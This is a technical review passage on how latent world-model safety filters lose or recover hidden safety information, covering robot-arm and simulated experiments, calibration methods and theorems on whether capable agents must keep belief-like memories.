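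The readout improved the fiber margin because it preserved the one variable that safety depended on. A designer can use it only after identifying that variable. Training here also required the true physical states and their rates of change, which a robot that learns from images does not have. Such a robot's world model also usually has memory, but the theory covers only encoders that depend on the current state alone. The experiments test a way of comparing encoders. They do not test a working safety system, because Mootz and colleagues did not build a filter that enforces the lowered barrier.

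### Excluding whole fibers

Lutkus and colleagues also address the information an encoder discards, but with sets instead of a margin. They count a representation as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. If the latent barrier keeps the representation within the set of safe representations, with an allowance of $L\gamma/\alpha$ for model error, the physical system stays safe.

In their example, two cars must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps three of the six state variables: the two coordinates of one car's position relative to the other and the heading of the controlled car. Safety depends only on the distance between the cars, so it doesn't vary within a fiber. An unmodelled disturbance can change the relative velocity by up to 1. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the allowance is 0.5, so the filter targets a minimum distance of 5. In simulation, this kept the cars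 far enough apart even when the disturbance always pushed them together.

The set-based method can reject representations unnecessarily. In the two-variable system with $a = 0.8$, every fiber contains unsafe states with a very large $x_2$, so no representation counts as safe. But no run reaches those states, and true safety never falls below 0.1. The fiber margin gives a useful guarantee here because it counts only reachable states. A designer could get a similar result from the set-based method by first restricting the state space to a region that the system never leaves.

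Lutkus and colleagues also trained an encoder to stabilise a cart and pole. The model-error bound gave an allowance of 3.13, while a direct calculation gave 1.93. They checked the theorem's conditions only on a grid of states, and say that this does not rigorously verify that the real system is stable.

### Allowing for errors in the state estimate

Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant, the agent may not know its current state exactly. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single estimated state with a set of states that could be the true one. It represents sets as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that can be passed through a neural network in a way that ensures the output set contains every possible output. The filter then evaluates each latent safety check at its worst point in the set of possible states.

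They tested this on a simulated drone that carries a load on a rod through a gate. The encoder reduces 16 variables to 8. Across five scenarios of increasing difficulty, the drone passed through the gate in all five with the set-based check, in one with a check at the estimated state alone, and in two when the filter subtracted a fixed margin. The fixed margin was 0.031, but on average the uncertainty lowered the check on vertical clearance by 0.070 and the check on swing energy by only 0.006, so the margin was too small for clearance and unnecessarily large for swing energy.

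In 4.1% of evaluations, the estimated state passed the check but at least one state in the set of possible states failed it. The true state may still have passed, so Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe these cases as false reports of safety. They acknowledge that their latent model is too inaccurate for the formal guarantee to transfer to the physical system, so the evidence for the method is five simulated scenarios.

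Their set covers uncertainty about the state before encoding. Better sensors would shrink that set but not a fiber, which depends on the encoder. In the two-variable system with an unstable hidden variable, suppose the agent knows both variables to within 0.05 before the encoder discards $x_2$. At $z = 0$, the worst case of the check $1 - z$ stays at 0.95 while $x_2$ grows without limit.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, include the measurement error in the barrier condition. The larger the possible error $\epsilon$ in the estimated state, the larger the safety margin their filter requires. If the robot approaching a wall with $\alpha = 1$ estimates its distance as 0.5 metres and could be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter would limit its speed to 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5.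 In general, the extra margin also grows with the size of the action, because an error in the state can make the effect of a strong action harder to predict.

In one simulation, a Segway's measured pitch angle was wrong by a constant 0.2. A standard filter let the Segway leave its safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the angle and position. In that run, the largest estimation error was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 that the measurement-robust filter allowed for. One of the theorem's assumptions therefore did not quite hold, but that filter still kept the Segway safe.

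The theorem also assumes that an exact measurement would determine the full state, so every fiber contains only one state. Dean and colleagues leave other cases to future work and suggest using estimators with memory, such as Kalman filters. Memory would help if the hidden variable affected later measurements, as $x_2$ does when $c \ne 0$. With $c = 0$ and an unstable $x_2$, two states with the same measurement history can end up arbitrarily far apart, so no finite $\epsilon$ is large enough.

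## How can missing safety information be found and restored?

A designer who knows which variable an encoder has dropped can restore it, as the safety-readout encoders did with the cart's position. Often, though, nobody has a list of the variables that matter. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call the resulting omissions "unknown unknowns". For example, a world model that learned from colour images may not represent temperature at all, whereas a Kalman filter can represent uncertainty about temperature because its designer made it part of the state.

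### Two failures on a robot arm

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the agent's observations are not enough to tell whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, they are enough to detect a failure once it happens but not to foresee it.

An experiment on the estimation gap used a Franka robot arm to hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. The task policy left the pan in place, so the safety filter had to lift it in time. In 20 trials, a filter that used both colour and infrared images always lifted the pan. A filter that used only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 85% of its trials.

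A simulated version shows how such a filter can go wrong. A vehicle heats up on a hot disc, but colour images show the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter trained on colour images kept the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter drove it off the disc in time.

The prediction-gap task used an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. Before the arm carried out each short sequence of actions, a world model predicted the probability of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger gave a probability that low to only one sequence that caused a spill.

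Missing information may not fully explain these low predictions. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, so a well-calibrated model that recognised a pouring motion but not the bottle's contents should have predicted a spill about half the time.

### How much an image reveals about safety

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information. Let $X$ be the observation and $Y$ the label "safe" or "unsafe". The score is $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$, the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes. Computing it exactly would require the true probability of each label given each image, so they estimate a lower bound:

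1. They label recorded observations and compute $H(Y)$ from the label frequencies.
2. They freeze the world model's encoder and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of each label from the encoder's output.
3. They use separate data to adjust the probe's confidence.
4. On further data, they average $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, where $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.
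5. They subtract this average from $H(Y)$ and divide the result by $H(Y)$.

The average in step 4 is the cross-entropy, which satisfies

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\big] \ge H(Y \mid X)$$

An imperfect probe therefore makes the score too low, never too high, apart from sampling error.

Suppose 10% of images are unsafe, so that $H(Y) \approx 0.47$ bits. A classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. A probe that gives every image a 10% chance of being unsafe has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, so its score is zero. The wax task shows a similar contrast:

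| Measure | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

Plain accuracy shows little of the gap between colour and infrared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe images, shows it about as well as mutual information does, because guessing scores 0.5 on it. The evaluation set was only a tenth of 40 recorded runs.

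In the rice task, colour images score 0.962 because they show a spill clearly. This score covers only the present safety label, so it can't be used to detect a prediction gap. To test for one, Kim and colleagues give the world model three steps of real observations, let it predict the rest of a 16-step sequence without further observations, and compare its predicted safety labels with the real ones.

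In the wax task, the colour-only model falsely predicted danger in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one run, it predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating, which helps explain why its filter did not learn to lift. In the rice task, overall accuracy barely distinguished the two models, at 98.2% and 98.5%, but in the roughly 1% of cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right three times out of four.

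### Did the sensor or the encoder lose the information?

A low score from a linear probe does not show whether the sensor lost the information, the encoder lost it, or the probe failed to extract it.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example in which the encoder loses safety information. A simulated ball moves through a maze with a block at a random position, and the camera shows the block. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter on the world model's representation didn't distinguish the scenes in any pair.

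Adding a safety-label predictor to the world model's training raised the share of pairs that the filter separated, but only to 10%. A second encoder, trained on safety labels alone and placed beside the unchanged world model, raised it to 86%. The second encoder works because the block is visible in the image, so it would not help with information the camera does not capture, such as temperature.

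### Extra sensors during training

A robot may have to work without an infrared camera even if its designer had one in the laboratory. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a world model, the third in their study, that receives only colour images but must reconstruct both colour and infrared images. This method, called privileged training, uses information that will be unavailable during deployment.

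| World model | Trials in which the filter lifted the pan | Infrared brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour, with infrared as a training target | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

The wax counts as overheated at a brightness of 0.75. If brightness rises linearly with temperature, the filter with infrared intervened at about 71°C on average. The filter with privileged training intervened at about 67°C, and its timing varied almost three times as much. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still couldn't accurately detect when lifting was necessary. The lift rate alone doesn't show this inaccuracy, because a filter that lifted the pan immediately would also score 100%.

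The mutual-information score did not predict the improvement. The encoder with privileged training scored 0.15, lower than the 0.221 of the colour-only encoder whose filter usually failed. But it predicted future safety better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.943 compared with 0.899. This may be because the mutual-information score measures only the encoding of the current image, while the world model also has a memory and can learn how actions change the temperature. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effect of better representations from that of better predictions of change.

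*PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged training more extensively. It trains one world model on camera images and another on privileged information from the simulator, such as the underlying state. An additional loss pulls the image-based representation towards one that also contains the privileged information. The networks that predict rewards and costs can also use the privileged information, as can the critics that estimate long-term totals. The policy uses only the image-based representation, so it can run without the simulator.

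On one simulated safety benchmark, Huang and colleagues report 136% better performance with 28% more training time and safety costs close to zero. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the loss that aligns the representations. Two other privileged methods did worse on that benchmark than a comparable method without privileged information. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents trained with those two methods could not make up for the information missing from their observations. They also acknowledge that privileged information did not help in every task.

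Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They show that the average value for an agent that sees the state, $\sum_s b(s)V^*(s)$, is never smaller than the best value from a belief, $V^*(b)$. From this they conclude that privileged training gives better policies and that agents without it underestimate risk. But the agent they deploy doesn't see the state, so it may not be able to achieve the higher value. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that has to listen for the tiger can't earn as much reward as one that sees behind the doors, however it is trained.

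For costs, the comparison can make the deployed agent look safer than it is. In the hospital where the ramp is risky on wet days and the lift on dry days, the comparison would predict no collisions, but an agent that can't see or remember the floor can't avoid them. The method itself can avoid this error because its critics estimate the costs of the policy that acts on images.

### Calibrating caution

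For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal calibration. They recorded 50 runs that ended in a spill and, for each, noted the highest failure probability the model predicted for the actions responsible. To accept at most about 12% of such actions, the filter uses the sixth-lowest of these 50 values as its threshold.

The guarantee assumes that the new spill is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so all orderings of the 51 values are equally likely. The new value then has at most a $6/51 \approx 11.8\%$ chance of falling below the threshold. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

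| Model | Pours from a full bottle (spills) | Pours from an empty bottle (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target for spills, but the colour-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours and behaved almost identically with full and empty bottles. Calibration made it cautious enough but could not supply the missing information.

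Mootz and colleagues found that an average limit can also conceal a concentrated risk. They calibrated each filter in the maze to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Representation | Accepted, all dangerous actions | Accepted, danger due to the block | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
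| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% |

The first filter meets its overall target but accepts more than one in seven of the dangers caused by the block. It compensates by being stricter about the walls, whose danger it can infer from the ball's position and speed. A planner reached 39% of reachable goals with the first filter, 32% with the second and 72% with the third. It also reached 72% without a filter, but many more episodes ended in a collision.

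Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be with a given representation by grouping similar representations and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. To reject every recorded dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least this share of the safe recorded actions. The overlap was 96–97% for the world model and 44–46% for the safety encoder.

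These figures are useful for comparing encoders, but they depend on cell size. Doubling the number of cells for the representation reduced the safety encoder's overlap to 37%. A trained classifier can also distinguish actions within a cell, which is why the actual filters refused far fewer safe actions.

A fixed threshold can fail when conditions change after calibration. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead adjust the filter as the robot runs. At each step, they measure the distance between the representation that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new observation. Recent errors determine the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value in that region. If the target miss rate is $\alpha$, the update is

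$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ controls how quickly $\alpha_t$ adapts. A miss ($\mathrm{err}_t = 1$) lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes the next region larger.

In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Predictions from several versions of the world model still agreed, so a filter based on their disagreement did not react enough, and the car crashed. The filter based on observed errors steered the car away from the obstacle.

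Without a cap on the radius, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\eta)/(T\eta)$, even if the steps are not exchangeable. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the difference is at most 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. Cao and Bansal cap the radius, and their guarantee for that version assumes that whole runs are exchangeable.

This method can detect only errors in what the encoder keeps, so it would never detect that the motor is heating up, because the heat does not affect the camera image.

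### Detecting aliasing without the hidden state

The lambda discrepancy can reveal aliasing without safety labels or a list of hidden states. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of estimating the value of an observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages the total rewards that followed the observation. One-step temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which assumes that the next observation contains everything relevant. Setting the parameter $\lambda$ to 0 gives the one-step method, setting it to 1 gives Monte Carlo, and values in between blend the two.

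Suppose a taxi passenger phones to ask for north or south, each equally likely, and the driver forgets the call. The driver goes north two times out of three, and earns 20 for the right direction and nothing for the wrong one. The average fare is $20 \times 2/3 \approx 13.3$ after a call for north and about 6.7 after a call for south. Monte Carlo estimation finds both values. The one-step method assigns 10 to both calls, because the moment of choice looks the same after either call and so gets a single value. The gap of 3.3 between the two methods' estimates shows that the driver needs a memory.

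If the driver chose north and south equally often, both methods would give 10 and the test would find no discrepancy. But Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy based on the observations has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all such policies do. If the observations determine the state, the discrepancy is always zero.

A discrepancy of zero under every policy does not rule out aliasing. In one example, the agent sees two colours in succession and must then go up if they match and down if they don't. Neither colour alone changes the expected reward, so the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Adding one bit of randomly chosen memory usually breaks the symmetry and reveals the aliasing.

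Allen and colleagues also use the discrepancy to train memory. Their agent learns two value functions from the same recurrent memory, each with a different $\lambda$, and an extra loss penalises the difference between them. In four large simulated problems, including Battleship and a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, the agent learned faster and finished with higher returns than an ordinary recurrent agent.

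For safety, the test's main limitation is that it uses only reward. If the hospital robot always takes the ramp, it earns 10 after both "wet" and "dry", so the discrepancy is zero. Applying the same test to collisions would reveal the missing information, because Monte Carlo estimation would give 0.1 collisions after "wet" and none after "dry", while the one-step method would give 0.05 for both. However, this requires a record of collisions, which is again a safety label.

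### Limits of the diagnostics

Safety labels are often hard to get without already knowing what is missing. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues took the labels from the infrared camera, so they already knew that temperature mattered and had a sensor for it. The data must also contain failures, because if every recorded observation is safe, $H(Y) = 0$ and the mutual-information score is undefined.

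Rare hazards, such as the warehouse robot's open floor hatch, barely affect the score. If an obstacle makes 10% of observations unsafe and the hatch is independently open in 0.1% of all observations, an encoder that always reveals the obstacle but never the hatch still scores about 0.98.

The score also doesn't measure how the omitted information changes after the data are recorded. Suppose two motors have the same distribution of excess heat when a designer records the images and labels. An encoder that omits the heat then gets the same score for both. After five seconds, less than 2% of the excess remains in a motor where it decays at a rate of 0.8 per second, while it has grown to almost 150 times its initial size in a motor where it grows at a rate of 1 per second. The linear test for safety-detectability distinguishes these cases, but it requires the equations of motion, which a designer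 working from images usually lacks.

Better diagnostic scores do not establish that behaviour is safer. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate evidence into four levels: a model's predictions, the plans it supports, the resulting behaviour and sustained operation. Success at one level does not guarantee success at another. They note that PIGDreamer's evidence comes from simulated control, and that work on the lambda discrepancy does not show that every ambiguity the measure detects affects safety.

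Wang and colleagues also found few direct tests of whether long-lasting memory errors cause harm in operation, and few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about dangerous actions and the risk of the plans an agent chooses using that model. The robot-arm experiments test physical behaviour, but only in short, controlled trials. Even for the filters that lifted the pan in all 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 80%.

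## Must a competent agent keep a belief-like memory?

The classical theory of POMDPs shows that a belief state is enough for optimal control, but not that an agent needs one. In the tiger problem, a five-value memory works just as well as a belief state. Several theorems are attempts at a converse, that an agent that performs well enough must have kept something like a belief. If good performance guaranteed that nothing important was missing, designers would have less need to test representations for missing information, but how much each theorem establishes depends on the tasks at which the agent has to perform well.

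### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator responds to the state $s$ of a system with an action $r$, and the two determine an outcome $z = \psi(s,r)$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$.

Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy. The regulator would then not have been optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can drop all but one of them without changing $H(Z)$. The simplest optimal regulator is thus a function $r = h(s)$, and Conant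 and Ashby count any such function as a model of the system. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) allows the outcome to be partly random.)

The function can be constant, however. Suppose a corridor light has to stay on day and night, and someone tapes the switch down. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is zero. The tape's action is the same day and night, so by this definition it is a model of the time of day. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copies its input would also count as a model, however complex the system. The outcome would also have zero entropy if the light were always off, so low entropy isn't the same as success. And in the proof the regulator can respond to $s$ itself, so the proof does not address partial observability.

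Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version for agents that see only part of their environment, in deterministic systems. Let $x$ be the agent's internal state, $y$ the state of the environment, and $G$ the set of acceptable pairs $(x,y)$. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty set $R$ that the pair never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief that the environment is somewhere in the set

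$$\psi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in R\}$$

These sets update consistently. If the environment's state is in $\psi(x)$ now, then after the next action and sensor reading it will be in the set for the agent's next internal state. The sets resemble belief supports but can be larger, because the definition lets the agent forget.

Every good regulator has such an interpretation, including those that succeed because of their environment rather than anything they do. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and say that such an interpretation may not be worth taking seriously.

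### When a memory must hold the belief

Wentworth repairs the original theorem in two stages. He first lets the regulator see an observation $X$ instead of the state $S$. The simplest regulator that maximises expected utility then chooses its action as a function of the belief $P(S \mid X)$. This again shows only that a belief is enough, because a regulator can produce the same actions without computing one.

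In the second stage, the agent sees $X$, stores a summary $M$, then receives further information $Y$ and acts on $M$ and $Y$ alone. $Y$ can determine which decision problem the agent faces. Wentworth proves that $M$ must be equivalent to the belief if the agent acts optimally, if $M$ carries no more information than optimal action requires, and if any two different beliefs call for different actions under at least one value of $Y$.

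Suppose an agent hears some reports about the tiger and stores a summary. It then reads a card that offers a ticket at some price between 0 and 1. The ticket pays 1 if the tiger is on the left, so the agent should buy it if its belief that the tiger is on the left exceeds the price. At a price of 0.90, an agent with a belief of 0.97 should buy and one with a belief of 0.85 should not, so the summary must distinguish these beliefs. The same is true of any two different beliefs, because some price lies between them. The histories "left" and "left, right, left" give the same belief, so they lead to the same decision at every price. A summary with no unnecessary information merges such histories and therefore has exactly one value of $M$ for each belief.

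If the card always named a price of 0.50, the agent would need only one bit to remember which side was more likely. It must keep the whole belief because the possible tasks vary. The requirement that storage be minimal rules out keeping the full history, which is enough to compute the belief but also contains much more.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Wentworth's argument assumes exact optimality, which real agents rarely achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows for suboptimal agents. The agent always observes the current state of its environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be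 at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

They show that the agent's choices then reveal the environment's transition probabilities. Let $P$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. One gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: try the action 50 times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times, or try it 50 times and reach $s'$ more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If $P = 0.3$, an optimal agent picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 14 and "at most $k$" from 15 upwards. The switch at 15 out of 50 gives an estimate of 0.3. In general, the error of the estimate is at most

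$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| Depth of goals, $n$ | $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ | $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.9$ | $P = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.015 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.0015 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate must reflect the dynamics accurately if its goals are long enough. But for a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the possible error exceeds that probability in every row of the table. An agent can meet the performance condition at a depth of 1,001 and still treat such a transition as impossible. Reducing the error bound to half the true probability would take a depth of nearly 9,000. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals about its next state need not know any transition probabilities.

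Simpler goals can also be used to estimate $P$, the probability of reaching $s'$ on one attempt. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, asks the agent to choose between reaching $s'$ on every one of $r$ attempts, which has probability $P^r$, and missing it on every one of $t$ attempts, which has probability $(1-P)^t$. If an optimal agent prefers three misses to one hit, but one hit to four misses, then $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318, so these two choices locate it to within about 0.02.

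These methods recover knowledge of how the world works, which is a fixed feature of the policy. A belief-like memory instead records what has happened so far and changes with each observation. In a fully observed environment the agent can see the current state, so success there is not evidence of such a memory. Richens and colleagues leave open what their result would be under partial observability.

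### Prediction as a bet

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies memory by having the agent bet on its future observations. Each bet uses a test of the kind found in predictive state representations, which pairs a sequence of actions with an event that the resulting observations may or may not satisfy. The agent bets for or against the event, the environment runs the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet doesn't affect the environment.

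Let $p$ be the probability of the event given the history, and let $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ be the margin, which measures how far the bet is from a coin flip. The better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac12 - m$. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$, its chance of success is $V = \tfrac12 + m - 2mw$. Its regret, as a share of the best chance $V^*$, is

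$$\delta = 1 - \frac{V}{V^*} = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac12 + m} = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

The fraction on the right grows with $m$. For any bet with a margin of at least $m_0$, therefore,

$$w \le \frac{\delta}{c(m_0)}, \qquad c(m_0) = \frac{4m_0}{1+2m_0}$$

By the bet lemma, an agent with low regret makes few wrong bets, except when the event's probability is close to one half, where a wrong bet adds almost no regret.

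Nayebi's first theorem for partial observability averages this over histories and tests. If the average regret is $\bar\delta$ and a share $g$ of the cases have a margin of at least $m_0$, the agent makes the wrong bet in those cases with an average probability of at most $\bar\delta/(g\,c(m_0))$. With an average regret of 0.02 and half of the cases at a margin of 0.25 or more, this upper bound is 6%. Because the theorem limits only the average regret, the agent can still fail badly at some tests, whereas Richens and colleagues require a limit on regret for every goal. The theorem also covers agents that act partly at random.

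Such bets reveal which outcome is more likely but not how likely it is. An event with probability 0.6 and one with probability 0.9 call for the same bet, and Nayebi constructs two POMDPs in which the best bets always agree although the probabilities differ. A second theorem recovers the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. For $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the estimate $\hat p$ is the average probability with which the agent chooses the event, and

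$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p - p)^2\right] \le 2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

In the tiger problem, the probability of hearing "left" next is 0.745 after one "left" report. Given ten lotteries with winning chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent would rather bet on hearing "left" than take any of the first seven, which gives an estimate of 0.7. With an average regret of 0.01, the bound allows a typical error of 0.15. If the predictions also follow a linear update rule, a third theorem shows how to recover an approximation of that rule from enough histories and tests.

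### Why low regret rules out some merging

Nayebi's memory theorem considers two histories that end in the same observation, so that only memory can tell them apart. Suppose some test has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + m_0$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12 - m_0$ after the other. If the agent's memory has the same value after both, it must bet on the event with the same probability $q$ each time. It is then wrong with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second, which averages to one half whatever $q$ is. By the bet lemma, its average regret on this pair is at least $c(m_0)/2$. If a share $A$ of the evaluation consists of merged pairs with a test of this kind, the overall regret satisfies

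$$\bar\delta \ge A\,\frac{c(m_0)}{2}$$

In the tiger problem, the histories "left, left, right" and "right" both end in "right", but the probability of hearing "left" next is 0.745 after the first and 0.255 after the second. The margin is 0.245, so $c(m_0) = 0.98/1.49 \approx 0.66$. An agent that remembers only the latest report merges these histories and has an average regret of at least 0.33 on the pair. If such cases make up a fifth of the evaluation, its overall regret is at least 0.066. An agent with an overall regret of 0.01 can merge histories with this margin in at most about 3% of the evaluation.

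The theorem does not require the agent to keep the most important distinction in the tiger problem, between hearing "left" once and hearing it twice. The probability of hearing "left" next is 0.745 after one and 0.83 after two, so the best bet is the same and a memory can merge the two histories without regret. They need separate memory values because opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, which is not part of these bets. The decision witnesses of Kutay and colleagues detect this difference because they measure the value lost in the task itself.

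The result is also less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Nayebi proves that if an agent predicts well from its memory, that memory must support those predictions. The result extends to an agent that is good at deliveries or chess only if those tasks contain decisions equivalent to the bets. The theorem also doesn't determine the form of the memory, since both a complete log of the past and an exact belief satisfy it. Two agents with vanishing regret must sort histories into the same groups only if we further assume that their memories contain no distinctions beyond those the tests require.

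### Goals about states the agent never sees

Cifuentes extends the result of Richens and colleagues to partial observability in a different way. The agent receives only observations, but its goals refer to hidden states. A goal might be to perform action $a$ in state $s$ a hundred times and reach $s'$ on at most 30 of them, which the agent could achieve without knowing it had.

It may seem that an agent that can't recognise state $s$ would be unable to pursue such a goal. But there is no deadline, so the agent can act at random. In a finite environment where every state is reachable from every other, random actions will eventually include $a$ in state $s$ as many times as the goal requires. Each of those occasions leads to $s'$ with probability $P$, whatever the agent has observed. The only decision that matters is the first, which commits the agent to "at most $k$" or "more than $k$". An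 agent that chooses well for every $k$ therefore reveals $P$, and with $n$ trials the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac1n, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 trials, this is about 0.07. The theorem requires $\delta < \tfrac12$ because an agent that chooses its first action by a coin flip always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choice reveals nothing.

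The best agent in this proof knows the dynamics accurately but has almost no memory. After its first action it moves at random, so it only has to remember that it has started. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a general agent needs a world model, but it gives no reason to expect a belief-like memory. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if goals also rewarded speed, because a fast agent would have to work out where it was and moving at random would no longer be optimal.

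The knowledge requirement disappears if the goals are defined only in terms of observations and actions. Suppose two hidden worlds give every sequence of observations the same probability under every sequence of actions. Any policy then has the same chance of achieving such a goal in both worlds, so the same policies are optimal in both, and an optimal agent's choices can't show which world it is in. Cifuentes gives the extreme case in which every hidden state produces the same observation. The transition probabilities then make no difference to any such goal, and an optimal agent need not know them. In less extreme cases, it is an open problem which transitions one could recover from an agent with these goals. Nayebi's theorems avoid this problem by recovering predictions of observations instead of hidden dynamics.

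### Safety variables that no task tests

Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Cifuentes gives an example that shows the same limit for hidden dynamics that don't affect the goals.

The hospital robot that passes a floor sensor delivers successfully equally often after "wet" and "dry", so a memory that merges the two readings has no regret on any delivery goal, even if the difference matters for safety. This also holds for longer or more varied delivery goals.

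A simple bet on collisions would not help either. If the robot takes the ramp, the probability of a collision is 0.1 after "wet" and zero after "dry". "No collision" is the better bet in both cases, so a robot that merges the two histories still has no regret. Suppose instead that the robot must choose between betting on a collision and entering a lottery with a 5% chance of winning. The collision bet is better after "wet" and the lottery is better after "dry", so a robot that merges the histories has an average regret of at least 0.25 on this choice. But among ten evenly spaced lotteries, only the one at 5% separates the histories, so the average regret over all ten can be as low as 0.025.

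A low average regret also guarantees little about safety when safety tests are a small share of the evaluation. Nayebi proves that if a group of tests makes up a share $b$ of the evaluation, the rate of merged cases within that group is at most $2\bar\delta/(b\,c(m_0))$. With an average regret $\bar\delta$ of 0.01 and a margin $m_0$ of 0.4, this bound is 4.5% when half of the tests concern safety and 22.5% when a tenth do. When only one test in a hundred concerns safety, the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit.

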